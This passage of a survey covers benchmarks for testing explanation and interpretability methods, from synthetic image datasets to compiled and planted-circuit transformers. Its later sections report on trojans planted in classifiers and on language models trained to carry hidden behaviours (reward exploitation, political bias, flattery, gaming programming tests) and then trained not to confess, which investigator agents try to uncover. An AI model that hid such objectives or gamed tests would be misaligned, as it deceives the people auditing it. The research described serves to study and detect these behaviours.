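In CLEVR-XAI, the researchers assume that a network that answers well must rely on the relevant objects. Kim and colleagues tested that kind of assumption directly with their benchmark, SMERF. Its pictures measure 64 by 64 pixels and show white objects at random places on a black background. Each picture can include a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, in any combination, which gives twelve kinds of picture that the team calls buckets.

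The objects stand for things in a photograph. A model that seems to recognise baseball bats might actually rely on a player and a glove, and SMERF imitates this with a rule that depends on the two boxes and ignores the letter. Seven rules produce the labels. Two are simple and involve one object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present", and the other five involve several. In one of those five, if the large box is present, the answer depends on whether the small box is too, and if the large box is absent, it depends on the letter.

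After training a network on each rule, the team tested it separately on new pictures from each bucket. Accuracy was close to 100% in most buckets and at least 90% in all of them. This is better evidence that the network learned the rule than high overall accuracy would be, because many buckets differ from one another by a single object. A network that does well in all of them must change its answer when a relevant object appears and keep it when an irrelevant one does.

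The researchers then ran ten well-known explanation methods, some in several versions, and measured the share of each heatmap's score that fell on the relevant objects. They counted more than half as a pass, so the results depend partly on that threshold. Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average. The exceptions were Gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes slightly, and three related methods, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation. But one version of DeepLIFT was the only one to pass in every bucket that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. Adding an irrelevant object to a picture also tended to lower the scores, even though the network's rule had not changed.

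Under the five complex rules, most average scores were below one half. The only method to pass in every bucket was a version of LRP, and it did so only on the rule that requires both boxes. Under the rule that switches between the small box and the letter, 13 of 15 method versions did worst on pictures with the large box and the letter B. The letter has no effect on the answer in those pictures, yet most heatmaps gave it more weight than the box. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not tell from its heatmaps which rule the network followed.

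SMERF's answer key may be incomplete for pictures with the large box and the letter B. The answer in these pictures also depends on the small box being absent, but an absent box has no pixels to mark, so the key lists only the large box. Benchmarks that put objects in fixed places can mark the empty spot, but SMERF varies where its objects appear.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

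Even a model that has learned its task perfectly may use features that are unrelated to the label. Suppose one device records x₁ = signal + noise, another records x₂ = noise, and the model has to predict the signal, which is unrelated to the noise. The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight of x₁, even though x₂ on its own is no help in predicting the signal.

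Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor because it helps a model suppress noise in another feature. If the signal and noise have equal variance, the best linear prediction from x₁ alone explains only half of the signal's variance, and adding x₂ explains the rest.

If the signal is 3 and the noise is 2, then x₁ = 5, x₂ = 2 and the model's output is 3. When signal and noise both average zero, Shapley values that treat the two features as independent are 5 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. If signal and noise are also normally distributed with equal spread, Shapley values that account for the relationship between the features are 2.75 and 0.25. The two versions give x₂ contributions of opposite sign, and neither gives it zero.

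Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) argue in *XAI-TRIS* that an explanation should not mark x₂. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, or if the researchers built the association into the data. They say people who use explanations often expect to learn which features are really related to what the model predicts. A doctor who saw x₂ marked in the explanation of a diagnosis might take it for a symptom. Clark and colleagues also cite a mathematical analysis of a two-feature example in which many popular methods can give a suppressor arbitrarily high importance.

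Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the opposite view, that the correct explanation consists of the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned a sensible relationship. By this standard the explanation must include x₂, because setting it to zero in the example changes the output from 3 to 5. If the second device broke, the predictions would become much worse.

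The second view is the right one for faithfulness, because an explanation that gave x₂ no importance would misdescribe how the model works and hide the damage that a broken device could do. The first view answers a different question, about the world that produced the data, and a method that answers it well can help a scientist look for causes of a disease. The doctor's mistake comes from confusing the two questions. A sentence such as "the model uses x₂ to remove noise from x₁" would avoid it, but a heatmap can't express that.

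One of the problems in XAI-TRIS also shows a difficulty within the first view. Each picture in that problem contains two shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background. The label is 0 if both shapes are lighter or both are darker, and 1 if they differ. Any single pixel is equally likely to be light or dark under either label, so, like x₂, it can't help predict the label on its own. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as important, because they built them into the rule. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but it means they aren't judging importance by association with the target alone. They also rely on knowing what was built into the data, which nobody knows for real data.

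### What XAI-TRIS found

XAI-TRIS consists of twelve datasets of 40,000 pictures each, again 64 by 64 pixels. The planted objects are T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in the game Tetris. The datasets combine four problems with three backgrounds: random noise, smoothed noise and photographs. One is the light-or-dark problem. In two others the shapes have fixed places, and in the fourth they appear anywhere, in any of four rotations. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels beside a shape reveal something about the noise underneath it and play the same role as x₂.

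Clark and colleagues trained up to three kinds of model on each dataset and ran sixteen explanation methods. For comparison, they added four "explanations" that ignore the model, including random numbers and a Laplace filter, which marks edges in the picture. On shapes that moved and rotated over smoothed noise, the two neural networks were 99.5% and 100% accurate. On the light-or-dark problem over the same background, both reached 100%. Yet on both problems, the edge filter scored better than nearly all of the explanation methods.

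In most cases the methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on plain noise, as the researchers had predicted. No method was best throughout. Networks with similar accuracy also produced very different heatmaps, which may mean that the networks worked differently, that the methods were unreliable, or both.

The edge filter's success shows that a method can score well on these two problems without any information about the model, so an equal or lower score is not evidence that a method explains the model. The filter may have succeeded partly because the shapes stood out so clearly. Clark and colleagues made the moving shapes strong enough for every network to learn the task, and they advise caution about the results for that problem.

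The drop on smoothed noise is harder to interpret. A heatmap that marks the background is faithful if the network subtracts the background noise and wrong if the network ignores the background, but XAI-TRIS penalises it equally in both cases. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to change the background pixels and check whether the network's output changes.

The same question applies to benchmarks whose creators did not have suppressors in mind. In BIFOLD's account of CLEVR-XAI, Samek says that the grey background contains no information and that a reliable method should leave it unmarked. But the lighting varies from scene to scene, and a network could use the background to estimate how bright the light is, which might help it judge an object's colour.

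Researchers have since put suppressors into more realistic images. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a public platform that combines XAI-TRIS with brain scans to which artificial lesions have been added. The model has to tell round lesions from irregular ones, and it can use the surrounding tissue to subtract the brain's own pattern from the lesion. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses both datasets in its experiments.

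### Removing parts and measuring the change

One way to get the truth about the model is to measure it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, drew cartoon birds that each have a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings. There are 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which gives 2,592 possible birds. The researchers picked 50 combinations as species and generated 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. To find out how much a network relies on the beak, they draw the same bird without one and record how far the network's score for the species falls. In symbols, the importance of part S in picture x is

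g(S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

where f is the score of the trained network. The measurement needs no assumption about which parts the network ought to use.

Blacking out part of a photograph may change a network's output simply because the network has never seen that kind of picture. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by including birds with missing parts in the training data. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training label gives those species equal probability. A bird without a beak is therefore an ordinary input, so any change in the score after the beak is removed reflects its loss.

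Removing one part at a time can miss the importance of parts that can substitute for each other. Applicant 2 would still be approved if only the clean record or only the guarantor were removed, so both would get an importance of zero. The same can happen to a bird's tail and wings if the network could recognise the bird by either one. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure relies on the network handling each part separately, which it may not do.

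Another of their tests handles substitutes differently. They know which sets of parts are enough to identify each species, so they compare the parts an explanation marks with the set that fits best. This test accepts any explanation that covers a sufficient set, even one that marks the wings when the network used the tail.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to three other kinds of data. For the first, they turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and kept 47 of the original 50 species, because some differed only in colour. For the second, they traced each silhouette's outline and measured the distance from the centre to each point on it, which produced a series of up to 1,251 numbers. To remove a part, they deleted it from the picture and traced the outline again, so a missing wing changes one stretch of the series.

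The third dataset is a table with three features, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether a function from Cortez and Embrechts, 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2), is greater than 0.6. A feature in a table has no obvious "removed" state, so the researchers lower it by one step and measure the change in the network's output.

They compared the importances given by nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP separately, with the measured importances. The similarity score in the table below adds up the overlap between the two sets of importances, and a perfect match scores 1.

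| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table of three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (two versions) | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

No method did well on every kind of data it was tried on. The differences on silhouettes are too small to rank the methods, because the three leaders' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.43 across pictures. Another measure, which gives 0.5 to a random heatmap and 1 to one that perfectly separates relevant from irrelevant places, reverses the order. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes but the highest score on this measure, 0.932, while Gradient scored 0.500. LIME divided each picture into regions before scoring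 them, which kept the empty background out of its heatmaps, but it distributed importance badly among the parts of the bird.

KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, failed almost completely on the time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest it failed because it treated every point as a separate feature and because they used few reference examples to save computing time. The result therefore counts against that configuration more than against Shapley values.

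Gradient's 0.980 in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the known answer is nearly the same quantity as the gradient. The known answer is the change in output when a feature drops by 0.01, and a gradient is the rate of change for very small steps. Several of the other methods measure the effect of replacing a feature with zero, which can be very different.

When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = x₃ = 0.5 in the formula behind the labels, lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by about 0.00006, because the sine curve is flat at its top, while lowering x₂ by one step reduces it by about 0.0028. By this standard, x₁ is the least important of the three features. But setting x₁ to zero would reduce the sum by 0.5, far more than setting either of the others to zero. Both measures of importance are valid, but a method designed for one will score badly when graded against the other.

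The researchers' networks also differed in quality, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.98 for the table, 0.89 for silhouettes and only 0.63 for time series. In a benchmark that takes its answer from the labelling rule, 0.63 would be a serious problem, because the network clearly has not learned the rule. One of the main advantages of this method is that, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue, the low score does not matter, because they measure what the network does, including its mistakes.

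### Writing the model by hand

The other remedy is to skip training and run the explanation method on the labelling function itself, as *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) did with LIME in one of its experiments. The function cannot make a wrong prediction, so any mismatch between LIME's explanation and the supposed correct one must come from an error in one of the two. This remedy doesn't work for some explanation methods, because they need access to a network's gradients or internal units, which a plain function doesn't have.

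In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) write small neural networks by hand, choosing the weights to make each one carry out a particular computation. They compare these networks to unit tests, the short checks that programmers write for pieces of software. One network adds up its inputs with fixed weights. In another, one feature can cancel the effect of a second, just as a patient's normal temperature is no longer reassuring if they have just taken a drug against fever. A third has features that add the same amount to the score of every class. These features cannot affect the prediction, so a correct attribution should assign them zero.

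When a method fails one of these tests, its developers know which kind of computation caused the failure, and they can rule out the possibility that the network learned something else. The tests have already revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of the methods.

Knowing the whole network is not enough to determine its correct explanation. XAI-Units can build a network for any Boolean formula, but it supplies known attributions only for simple AND and OR formulas. It uses a general metric for other formulas because their correct scores depend on which definition of importance the evaluator chooses. Handwritten networks are also much tidier than trained ones, so passing these tests is a minimum requirement. XAI-Units supplies trained versions for comparison, and other researchers have embedded more elaborate computations in larger networks.

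### When several rules fit the same data

Lee and colleagues wrote their networks by hand because different models can fit the same data equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. In one XAI-TRIS problem, for example, pictures with one label have a T near the top left corner, and pictures with the other have an L near the bottom right. A network could use only the top left and output "L" whenever the T is missing. It could do just as well using only the bottom right, or both places.

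Clark and colleagues count both places as relevant and accept that a network may use only some of the relevant pixels. One of their measures therefore gives full marks to any heatmap whose score falls entirely within the two places. This avoids penalizing a faithful heatmap that highlights only the top left, but it also gives full marks to a heatmap that highlights only the bottom right, even when the network never uses that corner.

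High accuracy can show that a model uses a planted object, but only if nothing else in the data predicts the label. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) came close to meeting this condition. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and drew the backgrounds for all six classes from the same collection. Their models were about 99% accurate, so the networks must have been using the shapes.

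The known answer assumes that the networks used every pixel of the shapes and nothing else, which may not be true. A network might tell a filled square from a filled circle by its corners alone, and a heatmap that marked only the corners would then score lower despite being correct. Domeniconi and colleagues then used this answer key to judge other metrics, so any error in it would affect those judgments too.

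*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) makes the same criticism of tests on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a typical test, researchers attach a small pattern to a random graph, train a network to detect it, and treat the pattern's lines as the correct explanation. The paper describes five pitfalls in this procedure. For example, the network may need only some of the lines because the rest repeat the same evidence. It may recognise one class and answer with the other by default, so the second class's pattern plays no part in the decision. Or it may be badly trained. In each case, an explanation method that correctly shows what the network used will get a low score. The paper proposes three new benchmarks designed so that the network has to use the planted evidence.

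Someone running such a test can check which parts of a picture the network uses by changing the picture and recording its answers. In the T and L problem, this means erasing the T, and adding an L to a picture that already has a T. If the network's answers depend on only one corner, the answer key should list only that corner.

### From simple pictures to real ones

Kim and colleagues repeated the SMERF experiments with the same objects and rules, but with photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds. The methods' scores in their worst buckets fell, and all were far below 0.5 even under the simple rules. The researchers conclude that results on plain backgrounds are roughly an upper limit on what to expect from real pictures.

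Hesse and colleagues, by contrast, found that their results hardly changed when they used more realistic birds with textured parts and photographic backgrounds, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. The two benchmarks may differ because of how they score explanations. SMERF measures the share of the heatmap that falls on the relevant objects, so scattered marks on a busy background directly lower the score. FunnyBirds mostly compares the parts of the bird with one another, so marks on the background matter less.

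A method's failure on a simple picture is stronger evidence than its success, provided that the evaluator has checked the answer key against the model. If a method cannot find one of two boxes on a black background, there is little reason to trust it on a chest X-ray. But Clark and colleagues mention the risk of rejecting a suitable method because of artificial tests that do not reflect the setting where it would be used.

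## Testing explanations on neural networks with planted mechanisms

A dataset with a known rule can show whether an explanation marks the right parts of the input. It is much less useful for testing an account of a network's internal computation, because two networks may implement the same rule in different ways. Testing such an account requires a network whose workings the researchers chose themselves. XAI-Units provides handwritten networks of this kind for testing feature attribution, on a very small scale.

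Researchers have planted larger mechanisms by compiling programs into a network's weights, training a network to follow a given circuit, training it to react to a secret trigger, or training a language model to hide a behaviour. The models become more realistic from the first of these methods to the last, but researchers know less about them. They know the purpose of every weight in a compiled model, but only the trained behaviour of a chatbot taught to flatter people.

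### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Every layer reads from a shared store of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Tracr translates each step of a program into a layer and reserves part of the residual stream for each variable, so the researchers know what every number in the stream means.

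One of their programs calculates, at each position, what share of the letters so far are x. For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks every x and then averages the marks over all positions up to the current one. The compiled model has four layers, and two of them do nothing:

| Layer | What it computes for "x a c x" | Part of the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | Nothing | No |
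| MLP 1 | Marks each x: 1, 0, 0, 1 | Yes |
| Attention 2 | Averages the marks so far: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Yes |
| MLP 2 | Nothing | No |

Many methods for explaining internal computation return a circuit, a set of components and connections that produce some behaviour. Suppose a method returns a circuit made of attention 1, MLP 1 and attention 2. Two of these three components belong to the program, so the precision is 2/3. These two are the program's only working components, so the recall is 1. A circuit with attention 2 alone would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

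Checking connections is a stricter test. Any layer can pass information to any later one through the residual stream, so there are 15 possible connections among the input, the four layers and the output. The program uses four of them: MLP 1 reads which letters are present from the input, attention 2 reads the letters' positions from the input and the marks from MLP 1, and the output reads the averages from attention 2. A method might find all of these except the link from the input to attention 2, and wrongly add links from the input to attention 1 and from attention 1 to attention 2. Three of its five connections would be right, a precision of 60%, and it would have found three of the four true ones, a recall of 75%.

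The missing link is a hard case even though everything about this model is known. A common way to test a connection is activation patching, which replaces the information it carries with what it would carry for another input. If the other input has the same length, its positions are also 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the swap changes nothing and the link appears irrelevant. Replacing the information with zeros instead would change the output, because attention 2 could no longer tell earlier positions from later ones.

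Compiled models are also unusually easy to interpret. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable is stored separately, whereas trained networks often store several variables in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training them to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model that counts x's went from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse. But a compressed model for sorting numbers, though almost perfectly accurate, seemed to have switched to a different way of storing each number's target position, so the original program no longer described it exactly.

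### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) keep the known circuit but let training find the weights. They swap activations between inputs. For example, they can run the program above on "x a c x" but give its averaging step the marks from "a x x x" (0, 1, 1 and 1), so the program returns 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. They make the same swap in the component of the new network meant to hold the marks, and train the network to return the same four numbers.

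An earlier version of this training stopped there, and its networks often relied partly on components outside the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output caused by swapping activations in a component outside the circuit. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap had the right effect every time on validation data. The full collection has 86 small transformers. One follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, a much-studied task that involves completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a ticket to" with "Anna".

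The weights of these networks are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained ones. However, the planted circuits may not be complete, because some components outside them affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them. The researchers note that many others consider zeroing unreliable. The position link in the compiled model suggests one reason the two tests might disagree.

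The team then compared five methods for finding circuits. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components it can switch off. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from a version of edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection.

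Planting the mechanisms may have influenced this ranking. The planted models had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them to perfection. The researchers suggest that the small gradients are one reason subnetwork probing and the basic version of EAP did badly. Those methods might do better on ordinary networks.

Finding MLP 1 is also easier than working out that it marks x's. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks with known circuits had tested only the first skill. It builds on InterpBench to test the second, by asking a language model agent to explain what a circuit's components do.

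### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes one network with a planted circuit and four ordinary language models, ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. It covers four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model stores a particular concept.

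In the planted network, the researchers check how well a method's scores separate true connections from false ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives about 0.5. Nobody knows the true circuit in the ordinary models, so there they measure how much of the model's behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces:

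f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers. The researchers measure it for the whole network (N), for the network with everything outside the circuit patched (C), and for the network with everything patched (∅). If these gaps are 4, 3 and 0, f is 0.75. The researchers calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. A summary called CMD measures how far f is from 1 across that range, and lower is better. A second summary gives better scores to circuits that help the model give the right answer.

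Across tasks and both summaries, a version of EAP called EAP-IG-inputs did best on average. It improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs. The results for indirect object identification allow a comparison with the planted circuit:

| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (CMD, lower is better) |
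|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and they note that it can misjudge the combined effect of connections because it tests them one at a time. Information flow routes, which looks for similarity between one component's output and another's input, matched EAP-IG-inputs on the planted circuit but was barely better than random on Qwen. The scores on the planted circuit and those on the language models don't measure the same thing,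 but the planted-circuit scores come from a single small network, which is too little evidence to say which ranking is wrong.

The other track starts with a hypothesis about the concepts a model uses. When adding 17 and 25, for example, a model might store whether to carry a one. If researchers replace that stored value with the value from 30 + 47, which requires no carrying, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A method passes each trial in which the swap has the predicted effect.

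Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best overall. It learns which directions in a model's activations to swap. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, gave no better results than the model's individual neurons. For the position of the right answer in science questions, DAS succeeded in 74% of trials on Llama, averaged over layers, compared with 69% for neurons and 55% for sparse autoencoder features. The researchers weren't surprised that DAS won, because it was the only method to learn its features from the hypothesis.

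All the methods did badly at finding a variable for carrying in arithmetic. They performed at chance on Gemma 2 2B and showed only faint signs of success on Llama. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have no such variable. With an ordinary model, they can't tell whether the methods missed it or it was never there. If a carry variable were planted in the model, a failure to find it would mean the methods had missed it.

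Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked well for circuits, and that extracting features non-linearly substantially improved results for concepts.

### Triggers hidden in image classifiers

Another test of an explanation method is whether it helps someone find a fault in a model. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve faults, known as trojans, in an image classifier by altering a small part of its training data. Four were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley emoji that made the model answer "bullfrog" wherever it appeared in a picture. Four were triggered by a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork,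 which made the model answer "cicada".

The researchers first gave 16 feature attribution methods pictures that contained a patch, and measured how well the heatmaps matched the patch's location. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, much as in XAI-TRIS. The test was easier than looking for an unknown fault, because someone doing that would not usually have pictures that trigger it.

They then tested nine methods that generate pictures designed to make the network give a chosen answer, and that need no examples of the trigger. They recruited 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 who saw the output of all nine. For each fault, participants looked at the generated pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than 50% of the time overall, and none worked for the style triggers.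 People who saw the output of all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Two of the four leading methods were the researchers' own.

Some faults also worked more reliably than others. The patches worked on at least 92% of test pictures, but the fork worked on only 31%. If a method fails to reveal the fork, part of the reason may be that the fork often doesn't affect the model's answer.

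### Language models with hidden behaviours

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it during training, then challenged four teams to find that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. Such exercises are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot take part again.

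Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an investigator agent, a language model that questions another model and uses tools to study it. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to, either by having them imitate answers that gave nothing away or by combining this imitation with a penalty for confessing. The 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging confessions produced 56 models.

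The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another language model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. This test is lenient, because the investigator can include a common fault such as flattery without penalty. The team ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful tools made the target model produce unusual kinds of text, with a helper model writing up to 100 varied prompts at once. The success rate was 58.0% when the target model continued raw text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when it was given the first words of its answer. Without the helper, these three techniques were no better than chat.

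Tools that read or alter activations did less well. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%. With this tool applied, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort looking into them.

The team also tested tools without an investigation, by putting the tools' output into a single prompt and asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the investigator, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the investigator often did not use its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it.

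The investigator also sometimes failed to interpret good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. With another model, which was selectively sceptical of AI regulation, similar evidence raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The standalone test measures whether a tool's output contains useful evidence, while the full test also depends on the investigator's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap between the two.

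### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

Planted mechanisms may be easier to find than learned ones. Compiled models keep their variables separate, and each InterpBench model performs only one task. Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to create an especially strong link between trigger and answer. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of its activations, from which simple tools can recover the topic. A behaviour that emerged gradually during general training might leave no such trace.

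Researchers usually reply, as they do for simple pictures, that failing an easy test is still informative. Gupta and colleagues argue that if a method cannot find the circuits in their small models, it will not give faithful results on the largest language models. Lindner and colleagues similarly treat passing tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

That argument holds only if the planted case is easier for the method being tested. The tiny gradients in InterpBench may make it harder for methods that depend on gradients, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might rely on features that only real models have. Casper and colleagues are unsure how much a failure on their benchmark counts against a method. A failure counts more if other methods succeed on the same model, because their success shows that the mechanism can be found.

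Planting a mechanism can also make a model harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied 80 small language models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule for making a decision, such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' general chat ability and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original model's. Wang and colleagues trained new versions on pairs of better and worse answers instead of examples to imitate, which repaired much of the damage. They then applied the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they favour. Its ability to reveal the rule improved most in the models whose general knowledge and chat ability had recovered most.

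They found a similar pattern in 19 models with harmless planted quirks. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). This evidence is correlational and mainly concerns one tool, so it does not establish that the damage hid the behaviours, but it is a good reason not to assume that every planted model is an easy case.

In AuditBench, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and learned to conceal it by imitation, and 22.2% of the time on models that had learned it from conversations and been penalised for confessing. On these harder models, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success by more than 2.1 percentage points.

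The winning tool, which has a model continue raw text, also had an advantage on models trained with documents because the task closely resembles how those models were trained. With this tool, the investigator succeeded up to 86.6% of the time. Some of that success may come from recovering the training material, which would not help with a behaviour the model learned another way.

Planting a mechanism sometimes fails or adds something extra. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. The paper's method for finding hidden behaviours worked on all seven, but these models already showed their behaviour clearly. The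 other six may not have had the documented behaviour, so an investigator who found nothing in one of them would not necessarily have been wrong.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in their training data had taught some of their models to continue past their answer and invent the user's reply. In the worst case, this happened in about two thirds of test responses. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed the error, an investigator who correctly reported the invented replies would have been marked wrong.

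Wang and colleagues recommend several checks before using a model with a planted behaviour. The model should show the behaviour only when the trigger is present, keep its knowledge and chat ability, and otherwise write and process text much like the original. All eleven earlier studies they compared had measured how often the behaviour appeared, but none had fully measured chat ability. If a model fails these checks, they suggest averaging its weights with the original's, which weakens the planted behaviour somewhat but undoes some of the damage. Even a model that passes may not resemble one that learned an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training. Because nobody knows which planting method best reproduces ordinary training, Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on models made in many ways.

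## Measuring faithfulness when the correct explanation is unknown

Most functional metrics for faithfulness, which are scores that need no human participants, are based on changing a model's inputs and recording its outputs. A bank can therefore check explanations of its own loan model without a planted mechanism or a list of correct answers. If an explanation ranks income as the most important input, removing income should affect the decision more than removing any other input.

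### Removing features in order

The basic removal test has four steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important according to the explanation.
2. Remove the top feature, usually by replacing it with a fixed value such as zero, and record the model's output.
3. Remove the next feature as well, record the output again, and continue until no features are left.
4. Plot the outputs against the share of features removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

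Researchers call this plot a deletion curve. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a smaller area is better.

Suppose a model computes f = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃, all three inputs are 1, and removing an input means setting it to 0:

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (correct) | 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.4 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ (reversed) | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.6 |

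Each removal covers a third of the horizontal axis. The area for the correct order is therefore (0.75 + 0.35 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4, where each number in the brackets is the average of two neighbouring outputs.

An area of 0.4 means little by itself. For this model and input, 0.4 is the best possible result, 0.6 is the worst, and random orders average 0.5. But a model that multiplied the three inputs would return 0 after any removal, so every ranking would have an area of about 0.17. As Lee and colleagues point out, such metrics usually give only a rough idea of how one explanation method compares with others.

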